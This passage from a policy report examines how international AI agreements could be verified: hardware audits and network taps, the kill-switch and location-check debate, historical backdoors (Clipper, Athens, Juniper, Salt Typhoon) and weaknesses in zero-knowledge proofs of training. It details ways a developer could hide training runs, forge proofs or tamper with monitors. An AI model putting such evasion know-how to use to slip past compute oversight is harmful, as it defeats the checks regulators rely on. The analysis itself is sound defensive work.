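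Cankaya describes two examples, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple computer hardware that both sides can inspect, and tells the inspectors only whether the object passed. TRIS uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed version of the radiation measurements. The proposed AI audit borrows the idea of a closed system that gives only a short answer.

According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build systems that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An AI audit needs far more complicated hardware than checking a radiation reading does, because it has to run an entire model. Cankaya therefore replaces the single shared machine with several that check each other.

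### What engineers have built

The closest working example that Cankaya found is TrustGuard, a research prototype that controls what an untrusted processor can send out. A small device called a sentry sits on the processor's only path to the outside world. The processor sends the sentry a record of the instructions it has carried out. The sentry repeats the arithmetic, compares the results, and uses cryptographic codes to check that nobody has altered the data in memory. It holds back any output until it has verified everything the output depends on.

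TrustGuard was tested in simulation, and its sentry was built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The sentry needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it works correctly. This supports the idea that a simple device can check a complicated one. But TrustGuard relies on a single sentry that everyone trusts, which is what Cankaya wants to avoid, and it checked an ordinary processor rather than a room full of AI chips.

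Other parts of the system are at different stages:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, including 60 devices that Deutsche Börse used to monitor its exchange network in Frankfurt | A commercial tap that can hash traffic at full speed, as far as Cankaya knows |
| Removing hidden messages from traffic | A prototype by Rice University researchers, using a programmable switch | A version built permanently into simple hardware |
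| Exact repetition of AI work | A demonstration on one small model | Faster software |
| Memory pinging | Early experiments with wiping memory | A working test that tells servers apart over a network |
| Blocking radio and power-line leaks | Standards for secure government rooms | Equipment cheap and simple enough to mass-produce |

### Costs and gaps

Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts. Cankaya's cost estimate for taps at the edge of a data centre assumes that total traffic is no more than about 100 times the expected customer traffic, which researchers still need to check.

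Storage could be very expensive. When a chatbot sends its answer one token at a time, each token typically comes with about 200 bytes of extra data, so a 500-token answer would take up around 100 kilobytes. If all 17 billion daily answers in Cankaya's example were that long, the prover would have to store about 1.7 petabytes a day or find a reliable way to reproduce the traffic. A full archive would also be an attractive target for thieves.

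Training is harder to monitor than inference. For inference, the taps can surround a group of a few hundred chips, because most heavy traffic stays inside the group. A large training run might need a boundary around the entire cluster, or taps on the very fast links between its servers. Cankaya thinks those taps would probably have to record random samples of the light, and engineers are still testing whether that works. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that thorough monitoring might take one tap or sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

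Outside monitors may be harder to accept politically than privileged access to the chips. The verifier gets no key that could update or disable a chip, but it gets a permanent presence in its rival's data centres. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the people who enter, the equipment they touch, the cables and the area around the building. Guards or inspectors could be bribed, so the prover might insist on teams from different backgrounds who watch each other. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country accompany inspectors at all times.

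The two sides also have to decide where to put the sealed rooms. If every data centre has one, confidential data never has to leave the building, but each room is another place where the data could leak. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre for the confidential computations, along with special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres that states want to check. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed rooms if the computation they require falls far enough.

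None of this equipment would detect a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem out of their design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, although chips already in use would be difficult to trace. Satellite images could help find large sites but might miss those underground or underwater. A state might also spread a training run across many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume this would reduce efficiency only slightly. If so, verifiers would have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

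## The case against privileged access, and the record it rests on

Critics of privileged access predict that if engineers build a way into a chip for one authorised party, somebody else will eventually find it and use it. They also predict that buyers who learn that a supplier's chips contain such a way in will look for another supplier.

The evidence about attackers comes mostly from telephone and network equipment, where governments have sought access since the 1990s. The best-known cases are the Clipper chip, the Athens phone tapping of 2004–05, the altered code in Juniper's firewalls, and the Salt Typhoon intrusions into American phone companies. All four concern access to private communications, so they are a better guide to proposals that would let a verifier handle a developer's data than to those that would only have a chip sign a number.

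### NVIDIA's statement

*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025 by NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, brought the argument to many people outside computer security. Reber notes that NVIDIA's chips run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI. Engineers normally protect such systems with several layers of security, so that one flaw cannot bring everything down. A kill switch would undermine this by giving an attacker a single function that could stop the chip regardless of the other layers. Reber compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

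Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the company was urging lawmakers to drop hardware tracking as well as kill switches. Reber's own text is narrower. Reber objects to hidden access and to controls that could disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent, but doesn't discuss export location checks. Reber also accepts phone features such as "find my phone" and remote wiping, because they are optional software that the user controls. By that standard, a licence-based off-switch would be unacceptable, but location software the customer chose to install would be fine.

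NVIDIA had a commercial reason to publish the statement, because it needed to reassure Chinese customers as well as persuade American lawmakers. Chinese regulators had questioned the company the week before, and it published the statement in both English and Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA had recently said that its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher without a halt in sales of its H20 chip to China, and it expected those sales to resume soon. This commercial interest does not make Reber's security argument wrong.

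In November 2026 NVIDIA announced that some foreign cloud providers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence location tool. The announcement came in the week its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA also opened three senior posts in compliance, security and intelligence, which Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, describes as meant to help it "stay out of trouble". By then NVIDIA had less to lose in China, as a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, cites an August company statement that revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero.

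The requirement is consistent with what Reber wrote about kill switches. When NVIDIA introduced the location service in December 2025, it said the service had no kill switch, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported. Customers know about the tool and can examine its code, which Martin notes is open source. But Reber's defence of phone-tracking features depended on their being optional, and Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these cloud providers. NVIDIA can still argue against kill switches, though it would have trouble arguing that a compulsory location check is unacceptable in principle.

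### The objection to the Chip Security Act

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy applied similar reasoning to the Chip Security Act as introduced in 2025. Its paper argues that an attacker who found a flaw in the location function might learn where governments, armed forces and businesses kept their chips, since manufacturers would sell the same products in the United States and allied countries. Old chips could also keep the flaw long after the export rules had changed, and security teams already struggle to protect equipment that is no longer supported.

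The Center is more worried that an attacker could use the mechanism to shut chips down. Under the Senate bill, the Commerce and Defense departments would study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center thinks manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch, which could endanger lives if a hospital or power company relied on the chips and had no backup.

That goes further than the bill, which called for a study of kill switches but did not order anyone to install them. Huizenga's June 2026 text also excludes chips in the United States and says that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch. Manufacturers might still put the same firmware in every chip, so the Center's concern about a flaw spreading to domestic customers remains reasonable. Its prediction that verification would need extra components and more power looks weaker now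 that NVIDIA offers location checks as software.

The Center has long opposed encryption backdoors, including in comments on British surveillance law, so its position predates this bill. It also publishes submissions by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group whose members prefer that governments not dictate product design.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it sold to Chinese customers. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It also cited American lawmakers' calls for location functions in exported chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese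 law. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

The regulator's statement offered no technical evidence of a backdoor. It said serious security issues had "been exposed", whereas the official English report, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), said only that the chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks. Much of its case rested on what Americans had proposed or thought possible. Still, a Chinese buyer had no easy way to check NVIDIA's denial, because NVIDIA controls the firmware. The episode supports the critics' point about trust, because a proposal in Congress was enough to raise suspicion of a chip already on sale.

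China had its own reason to raise the alarm, since it wants its companies to depend less on American chips. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) quotes Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of China's industry ministry, as saying the summons was consistent with international practice. Other experts it cites predicted a huge blow to NVIDIA's global business if the risks proved real.

It is hard to tell whether distrust has driven buyers away. NVIDIA's Chinese data-centre sales fell to almost nothing, but American export controls and Chinese government pressure both pushed them down. In December 2025, after President Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200, TRT World reported that analysts doubted the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it. Individual customers may have had little say. Elsewhere, some data-centre operators were using Fleet Intelligence before NVIDIA required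 it. They evidently accept a location check they know about, although they may feel they have no good alternative to NVIDIA.

### The Clipper chip

NVIDIA and the Center both use the Clipper chip as a historical warning. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it, so the National Security Agency (NSA) quickly designed a chip with built-in access for wiretaps and persuaded AT&T to use that instead. The government announced Clipper in April 1993.

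Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in it the following year. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how the access was supposed to work:

1. Two phones agree on an 80-bit session key, which encrypts the call.
2. Each chip sends a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. This contains the chip's 32-bit serial number, a copy of the session key and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypts the copy with its own "unit key", and then encrypts the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips share.
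3. Police with a wiretap record the call and the field. They open the field with the family key and read the serial number.
4. They send the serial number to two agencies, each of which holds one share of the unit key.
5. They combine the shares, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

A chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid field. But the receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't check whether the field contained the right session key and could only test the checksum. The checksum was 16 bits long, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could test random fields on their own chip until one passed, then send that one. The other phone would accept the call, but police would find nothing useful in the field.

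Blaze's methods helped users avoid the wiretap, but NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, quotes his draft as saying that none of them let an attacker read encrypted traffic. Finding a false field took about 28 minutes, which was too long to wait before a phone call, though the delay would matter less for email. NIST added that government researchers had known that a determined user could defeat the feature. With a 32-bit checksum, the same search would have taken 65,536 times as long, or about three and a half years.

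The Center is therefore wrong to say that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the backdoor. NVIDIA's claim that malicious parties could tamper with the software doesn't fit Blaze's account either, because he used the chip's ordinary interface. The flaw went unreported for about a year after the announcement, and there is no public evidence that anyone stole the government's keys or read a call without permission.

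Clipper is more useful as a warning about dishonest provers. Blaze's false field passed the check without giving the police what they needed, much as a forged attestation might satisfy a verifier. In zero-knowledge terms, the scheme lacked soundness. Modern attestation relies on digital signatures, which nobody could forge with a few thousand guesses, but the verifier must still check that a valid signature establishes the claim.

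Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better checksum, because the growing database of keys would have attracted thieves and customers had to buy special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip, and the government encouraged it by agreeing to buy a significant number of the phones, which cost more than $1,000 each. That fits the critics' prediction about buyers, although the price probably also put people off.

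The police also managed without privileged access. Blaze cites an official report that they encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010 and that the encryption never stopped them from getting the evidence. Investigators could often find the unencrypted text on a computer at one end of the conversation.

### The Athens phone tapping

The Athens case is much stronger evidence for the critics. Between August 2004 and March 2005, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones belonging to Vodafone Greece customers, including the prime minister, several of his ministers and senior naval staff. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the wiretapping from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

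Ericsson, the Swedish company that made Vodafone's telephone switches, had built a function for lawful wiretaps into them. It copied a call and sent the copy to a line used by the police. A separate management program recorded each request, so an auditor could compare the requests with the taps that were running. Vodafone had not bought the management program, but a software upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying function anyway. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal article saying that a phone company would have had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords to activate the function.

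Vodafone therefore had the equipment for tapping phones without the means of auditing it. The intruders took advantage of this in several steps:

1. They changed 29 blocks of the switch's software while it was running, using a feature that lets engineers install updates without cutting off calls.
2. Their code started the copying function directly, so no request appeared in the usual records.
3. It stored the tapped numbers in a separate part of the switch's memory.
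4. It hid itself from the command that listed active programs. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that it also falsified the checksums that technicians used to look for altered software.
5. It left a way back in. An innocent-looking command followed by six spaces switched off the log and the alarm that would have reported this.
6. The switch sent copies of the calls to a set of "shadow" mobile phones, where the intruders could listen or record.

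On 24 January 2005, an update to the intruders' software accidentally exposed the tapping by stopping some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers examined saved copies of the switch's memory and found the list of tapped numbers, along with software equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code. They told Vodafone on 4 March, about seven months after the tapping began.

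Vodafone removed the software four days later, which probably warned the intruders before police could locate the shadow phones. It also lost access logs and destroyed visitor books during the investigation. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million in December 2006. Investigators found no recordings, so nobody knows how much the intruders heard. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not identify the intruders, but the podcast Darknet Diaries lists a later report that a Greek prosecutor had issued an arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent.

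Intruders this skilled might have been able to write their own copying function, but the wiretap feature meant they didn't have to. They also depended on the update system, which let them change the switch without anyone noticing an interruption. A chip designer would take a similar risk by adding a monitoring function but leaving it switched off, or by supplying the function before the tools for auditing it. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest keeping logs on a separate computer with its own software, so that an intruder in the switch can't rewrite them.

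### Juniper's altered generator

The intruders in Athens switched on a dormant function, while in the Juniper case somebody replaced a number that determined who could use a possible backdoor. Juniper Networks makes firewalls, which companies and governments also use to encrypt traffic between their offices. The encryption keys need to be unpredictable, and some of Juniper's firewalls generated random numbers with Dual_EC, a method that the NSA had developed and NIST had standardized in 2006.

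Dual_EC uses two public points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. The generator keeps a secret number, s. Its output reveals most of the point s × Q, and its next secret comes from s × P. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that this is dangerous if someone knows a number d for which:

P = d × Q

That person can multiply the output by d. Since d × (s × Q) = s × P, the result is the generator's next secret, which determines all the later "random" numbers. The output leaves out 16 bits, but the eavesdropper can recover them by trying about 65,536 possibilities. The calculation is impractical for anyone who doesn't know d.

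Juniper used its own Q instead of the one in the standard. In 2012 somebody changed Juniper's Q without authorisation, presumably to a value whose d they knew. The altered Q had been in Juniper's products for about three years when the company announced, in December 2015, that it had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt customers' traffic. It had also found a separate hidden password for taking control of some firewalls.

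*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) found that Juniper had meant to run the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack. A programming error kept the second generator from running. Nobody has publicly proved who changed Q or how much traffic they read, and it isn't known whether anyone had the d for Juniper's original Q.

The encryption kept working normally, so customers had no reason to suspect a problem. A verification system could be vulnerable in the same way if a chip accepted licences or updates from whoever held the private key matching a built-in public key. An attacker who replaced that public key with their own would take over this existing function. The owner might notice only when a legitimate licence or update stopped working.

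### Salt Typhoon

Since 1994, American law has required telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024, investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into several of those companies. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information covered by court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

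By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine affected companies, and officials thought the campaign had probably lasted one to two years. China denied involvement. The full damage is not public, but Chinese intelligence could have used lists of wiretap requests to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

The joint statement did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. They could have stolen call records from the companies' ordinary networks, so the breach would have been serious even without a wiretap requirement. The case is better evidence that intruders look for such systems once they are inside. An AI verifier's records could attract intruders too. Smugglers could use a list of chips under investigation, for example, to learn which of their routes officials had discovered.

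### Keys under doormats

After the Athens case became public, Blaze argued that built-in wiretap functions had become inviting targets for abuse. Spinellis reports that Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, made the same point and stressed good logs and procedures. Blaze and Bellovin later joined 13 other specialists in writing *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a response to American and British officials who wanted access to encrypted messages.

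The paper gives three technical reasons to expect guaranteed access to weaken security. Many systems delete each encryption key after use so that an attacker who breaks in later can't read old messages. Guaranteed access would require somebody to keep the keys or the messages. It would also make systems more complicated, and each added function can interact with the others in ways engineers don't foresee. Finally, the people who held the keys would become a target, because anyone who stole the keys could read many users' messages.

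Only some of this applies to AI verification. A location ping doesn't require anyone to keep old messages or the keys to them, but an archive of a data centre's traffic, like the one in Cankaya's system, might. Extra complexity is a problem for every scheme, though much less for a ping than for a processor that inspects all the data entering a chip. AI chips already rely on their manufacturer's keys, so a system that used those keys would make an existing target more valuable. The added danger would depend on what the new function could do.

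*Keys Under Doormats* also asks which governments should have access, and whether a British company whose messaging app has users in China would have to give Chinese police access. Chipmakers could face a similar question. Once the United States requires verification functions in exported chips, China or another country with a large market might demand access to them as a condition of sale.

### What a signed ping exposes

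Supporters of location checks reply that the critics are describing a different kind of access. A chip's reply to a ping contains none of the owner's data, and the chip keeps working even if it fails the test. Infobae makes the same point about the Chip Security Act, which would let officials locate chips but not turn them off. Security specialists cited by TRT World think engineers can build location checks without compromising the chip's integrity or customers' confidentiality.

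This answers most of Reber's objection, which was about disabling chips. It also distinguishes a ping from the Athens function, which Ericsson had designed to copy calls. Somebody who took control of only a ping service could make a chip sign numbers and could estimate how far away it was, but couldn't use the replies to read a model or stop a data centre.

The Center's concern about location data is harder to dismiss. A ping gives only a rough distance, but a government would compare it with a register of the chips' declared locations and users. Anyone who stole that register would learn far more than from the pings. The software that answers pings could also contain bugs, and if it ran as firmware, an attacker might be able to exploit one to gain much greater control of the chip.

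The suspicion that location checks will lead to stronger controls also has some basis. Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that he planned to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. As Infobae describes it, the bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Congress would have to pass that bill separately, but almost all of Reber's argument against kill switches would apply to it.

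### Which kinds of verification the cases resemble

The cases can be sorted by what the access let someone obtain. Salt Typhoon appears twice because the hackers took both private communications and records of surveillance.

| What the access gives | Cases | Most similar forms of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Athens, Salt Typhoon | Processors on a chip's data path; network taps and sealed rooms that handle the developer's data |
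| Keys that unlock content | Clipper, Juniper | Encrypted links between flexHEG devices; any scheme that stores decryption keys |
| Records of who is under scrutiny | Salt Typhoon | Chip registers, location records and audit logs |
| A signed measurement | None, although Clipper's weak checksum shows how a false report might pass | Location pings and attestation reports |
| The power to disable | None | Expiring licences and kill switches |

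The Athens wiretapping and the Juniper backdoor are the most troubling precedents for flexHEG, which would put a processor in the path of almost everything a developer wants to keep secret. Its designers have tried to address the danger with an open design, outside inspection and updates that need several signatures. The comparison with Athens is imperfect because Vodafone had no similar protection against changes to its switches, but the intruders there showed how much an attacker can hide after taking control of the software.

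The four cases provide little evidence about kill switches, the main subject of NVIDIA's statement. In all four, the access was useful for reading communications, and nobody used it to shut down a network. The argument against kill switches therefore depends on judging that attackers could take over a disabling function as they took over the Greek wiretaps. That seems plausible, particularly if every chip has the function and one key controls it, but these cases can't show how likely it is.

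We can't calculate a failure rate for wiretap systems from these cases either. Critics cite cases in which something went wrong, while phone companies in many countries have operated lawful wiretaps for decades. But the Greek tapping came to light because of a mistake in the intruders' software, and other intruders may have been more careful. The lack of a known disaster involving location pings is even weaker evidence of safety, because NVIDIA has only just begun to require them.

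## What a zero-knowledge proof leaves unproved in a working system

Zero-knowledge proofs can remove some of the access that other proposals need, but someone still has to establish that the proof covers all the relevant computing, that it describes what real machines did, and that the proof software works. Some of those tasks require privileged access again.

The mathematical guarantee also applies to the protocol as defined, and a practical version may differ from it. In the June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the main security analysis lets the verifier pick steps from the whole run after it has ended, but the cost estimate covers storage of only the last 100 steps. Storing every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes.

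The developer could instead keep occasional checkpoints and recalculate the steps between them, provided the recalculated steps matched the originals bit for bit. Or the verifier could check each stage of the run before the developer deleted that stage's data. According to the paper, checking in stages would need its own security analysis, and the published error rates would not apply.

### Runs that nobody declared

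A proof that a declared run followed its specification does not show that the developer ran nothing else. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and declares a run on 16,000 of them. The proofs for that run could be flawless while the other 4,000 chips trained a second model. In 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) at 40 per cent of full speed, those chips would perform:

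4,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. To find the second run, the verifier would have to learn about the other chips from a register, an inspection or an informant. The developer could instead supply a proof for every workload on every chip, as in compute accounting. But the June 2026 protocol covers only one kind of training, and someone would still have to count the chips.

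An undeclared run could also feed into a declared one. The starting weights should be random numbers, but the developer's commitment to them doesn't show where they came from. A developer could secretly train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, declare its weights as the starting point, and train for another 8 × 10^25. The declared run would stay below a limit of 10^26 and every proof would be valid, but training the finished model would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

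Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proof of the starting weights' origin to a later version. A natural solution would be to require the developer to generate these weights from a public random number with a standard program, so that others could check the result. The researchers say this still needs exact rules for how the program works and how it stores the numbers.

Some claims are also weaker than they sound. The protocol can show that training followed the declared procedure, but not that the finished model performs well or behaves safely. The developer could also prove that a public classifier flagged less than a certain share of a random sample of the training data. To conclude that the data contained nothing dangerous, a regulator would have to trust the classifier, and a developer might choose material that it was likely to miss.

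### Someone has to watch the machines

The June 2026 protocol needs an independent record of the traffic between servers, so that a developer can't prove things about a run that never happened. Either the verifier's tap or the attested network card can supply this record, but each requires a different kind of trust.

| | Verifier's tap | Attested network card |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | That nobody has altered the tap or sent traffic around it | That the card runs the firmware it reports and nobody has stolen its keys |
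| What the developer must trust | That the tap sends out only the agreed values | That the card's firmware does the same |
| Role of the manufacturer | Small, if both sides can inspect the tap | Large, because it signs the firmware and vouches for the card's identity |
| State of the hardware | Commercial taps exist, but an open design that hashes 400 gigabits per second is still a research goal | Many clusters could use existing cards, though some hash too slowly |

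The card is a form of privileged access, and its reports are only as reliable as its attestation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see the card as a way to start early, and want every site to eventually use physical taps.

Hashing speed is another problem for the card. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 can hash about 10 gigabytes per second in software, but a 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry 50 gigabytes per second. According to the paper, large clusters would need cards with dedicated hashing hardware.

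In the paper's formal analysis, the tap mixes a secret key into its hash calculation so that the verifier can't use the hashes to test guesses about the traffic. The developer and the tap know the key, but the verifier must not learn it, even though the verifier owns the tap.

Since the developer knows the key, it could calculate a convincing value for traffic that never existed. The verifier has to be sure the values came from the tap, which requires physical control of the device and its connection. The paper leaves open what happens if someone compromises the tap or if its operator colludes with the developer. Moving the key into a trusted execution environment might help, but the parties would then have to trust that environment's manufacturer.

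The verifier also needs to know which part of the traffic belongs to which part of the calculation. The developer's software sets this mapping when training begins, and the format can change with the settings of NVIDIA's communication library. The paper suggests a modified library, a separate signed program, or a special mode that NVIDIA would support. With the special mode alone, the verification community would not have to maintain its own software, but even a physical tap would then depend partly on NVIDIA.

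### Flaws in the proof software

Auditors regularly find serious flaws in the software that produces and checks proofs. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024 in systems that use SNARKs, a common type of short proof that the verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Of these, 124 (88 per cent) broke soundness, 14 broke completeness and three broke zero knowledge.

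Most of the flaws (99) were in "circuits", the lists of equations that the prover's numbers must satisfy. Suppose a program needs a square root. The prover can supply the root, and the circuit can check the root by squaring it. If the programmers forget to include that check, the software still passes every ordinary test, because an honest prover supplies the correct root. A dishonest prover could then supply any number. In 95 of the 99 cases, the circuit had too few checks.

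Flaws specific to SNARKs were common in the audit reports that Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed, appearing in 75 of 107. The survey doesn't show how often proof systems fail, because many of the reports didn't include a working attack and the sample leans towards flaws that auditors know how to find.

A later flaw affected RISC Zero, the proof software that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use as their reference. Versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 lacked a check on many basic instructions, including division, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-52484 Detail*, published in the US vulnerability database in June 2025. A malicious prover could have exploited this to prove that a program had given a result it hadn't. An AI developer might have used it to produce a valid-looking proof of a false claim about training.

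Christoph Hochrainer reported the flaw through a bug-bounty programme. The company rated it "Critical" and paid a bounty, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025). The company fixed the flaw in version 2.1.0 and disabled version 2.0 on its official services for checking proofs on blockchains. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its 23 June assessment, which appears in GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database.

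GitHub's formal severity score was 2.7 out of 10, or "low", partly because nobody had reported an attack. A regulator who relied on that score might have delayed an update that the company considered critical.

The June 2026 proposal came a year after the fix, so a new system could start with corrected software. But it would need new circuits for floating-point arithmetic, and Chaliasos and colleagues found most of the flaws in circuits.

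### When the prover writes its own challenges

Many proofs depend on random challenges that the verifier sends after the prover has committed to its numbers. The Fiat–Shamir transformation replaces each challenge with a hash of what the prover has sent so far. The prover can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later. The hash's input has to include everything the challenge is meant to test.

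*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, reports that six proof systems broke this rule: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each left some of the relevant values out of the hash, so the challenges didn't properly test them. OtterSec found that a dishonest prover could "prove" mathematically impossible statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. Each fix took one or two lines of code. Four teams made the change within a week of OtterSec's report, but Expander's team took about three months and Ceno's about four.

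OtterSec partly blames research papers, which usually describe the version with a live verifier, so programmers have to work out what belongs in the hash. Ordinary tests also miss this mistake.

Even correct software relies on an assumption about the hash function. Cryptographers have proved Fiat–Shamir sound for an imaginary hash function that behaves completely at random. Earlier researchers had found failures with real hash functions only in protocols designed to fail, but *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) demonstrates one in GKR, a standard and widely studied protocol. In the cases the paper constructs, an attacker could prove a false statement.

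This was a weakness in a general method, so no software update could resolve it. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting in theory but still "highly contrived" and unlikely to lead to practical attacks. However, the result means cryptographers can't justify every use of Fiat–Shamir with one general proof. The June 2026 design relies on the same idealised hash function, though its proofs belong to a different family from GKR.

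An AI verifier may be able to avoid Fiat–Shamir. Blockchains use it because they have no live verifier, but an inspector could send a developer fresh random challenges. However, the proof would convince only that inspector, because other governments couldn't tell whether the inspector and the developer had agreed on the challenges beforehand.

### Attacks on live systems

Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK system when they wrote, but in February 2026 someone took about $5,000 from Veil, a service for private cryptocurrency transactions. Days later, researchers found the same flaw in Foom, a blockchain lottery, and removed about $1.5 million before thieves could take it. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that both services had skipped the last step of setting up their proof system, so their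 verifiers accepted forged proofs.

The main type of proof in the June 2026 design doesn't need that kind of setup, but a sound proof system can still fail if someone installs it incorrectly.

Nothing visible happens when a verifier accepts a false proof about AI training, whereas people notice a theft because money disappears. A state that found a flaw allowing false proofs would also have good reason to keep it secret instead of claiming a bounty. Some blockchain services reduce the danger by accepting proofs only from approved provers, but that wouldn't help here because the developer has to be the prover and is also the party that might cheat.

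Disclosing a flaw could also be difficult. Researchers found two flaws in Succinct's proof system, SP1, that together allowed false proofs. Blockworks' *Succinct's SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that Succinct told its customers and fixed the problem before any money was at risk, but that critics wanted more openness. In AI verification, the developer would be one of the customers. If it learned of a flaw before the verifier did, it could produce false proofs in the meantime. After any fix, the verifier would have to ask for new proofs of earlier work, and the developer might no longer have the data needed to produce them.

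These failures are less dangerous for a chip's owner than a stolen update key would be. A soundness flaw may lead the verifier to believe something false, but it doesn't give anyone control of the developer's chips. Only a failure of zero knowledge would expose the developer's secrets, and the survey found just three such failures. Replacing privileged access with proofs therefore moves much of the risk from the developer to the verifier.

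### How much better engineering could help

Supporters can reasonably answer that software improves when people look for its flaws. Audits found 101 of the 141 vulnerabilities in the survey. In August 2026 zkSecurity described automated tests that had found seven new bugs in three proof systems and reproduced a known soundness flaw in RISC Zero. The new bugs concerned completeness and correctness. Such bugs matter in AI verification because an honest developer who couldn't produce a proof might appear to be cheating.

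AI tools can also help find flaws in verifiers. Axiom, which develops proof systems, reports that its AI auditor found a soundness flaw in two verifiers and built a working forgery to demonstrate it. A dishonest developer could use the same kind of tool to search for flaws the auditors missed.

Formal verification goes further than testing. Engineers specify exactly what the software should do and prove mathematically that the code does it for every possible input, including dishonest ones. This could rule out a missing equation in a circuit, but it can't reveal a necessary rule that the engineers left out of the specification.

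A verifier could also demand two proofs from independently built systems. Suppose the developer has a 10 per cent chance of knowing a usable flaw in each. If those chances were independent, it would have a 1 per cent chance of being able to deceive both. But OtterSec found the same type of mistake in six systems built by different teams, so the real chance would probably be higher. Both systems might also run the same checking program, and an error in that program would affect both proofs. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* argues for simpler code as well as several security teams, which would make shared mistakes easier to spot.

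None of this work would find an undeclared run or a compromised tap.

### What people can learn without breaking the proof

Zero knowledge limits what the proof reveals, but a verifier can observe more than the proof. In the June 2026 protocol, the verifier also sees the length of the run, the size of the proofs, the tap's values and whether each check passed. The commitments reveal how many layers the model has. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that regulators already receive this sort of information. However, a rival state might find it more useful than a regulator would.

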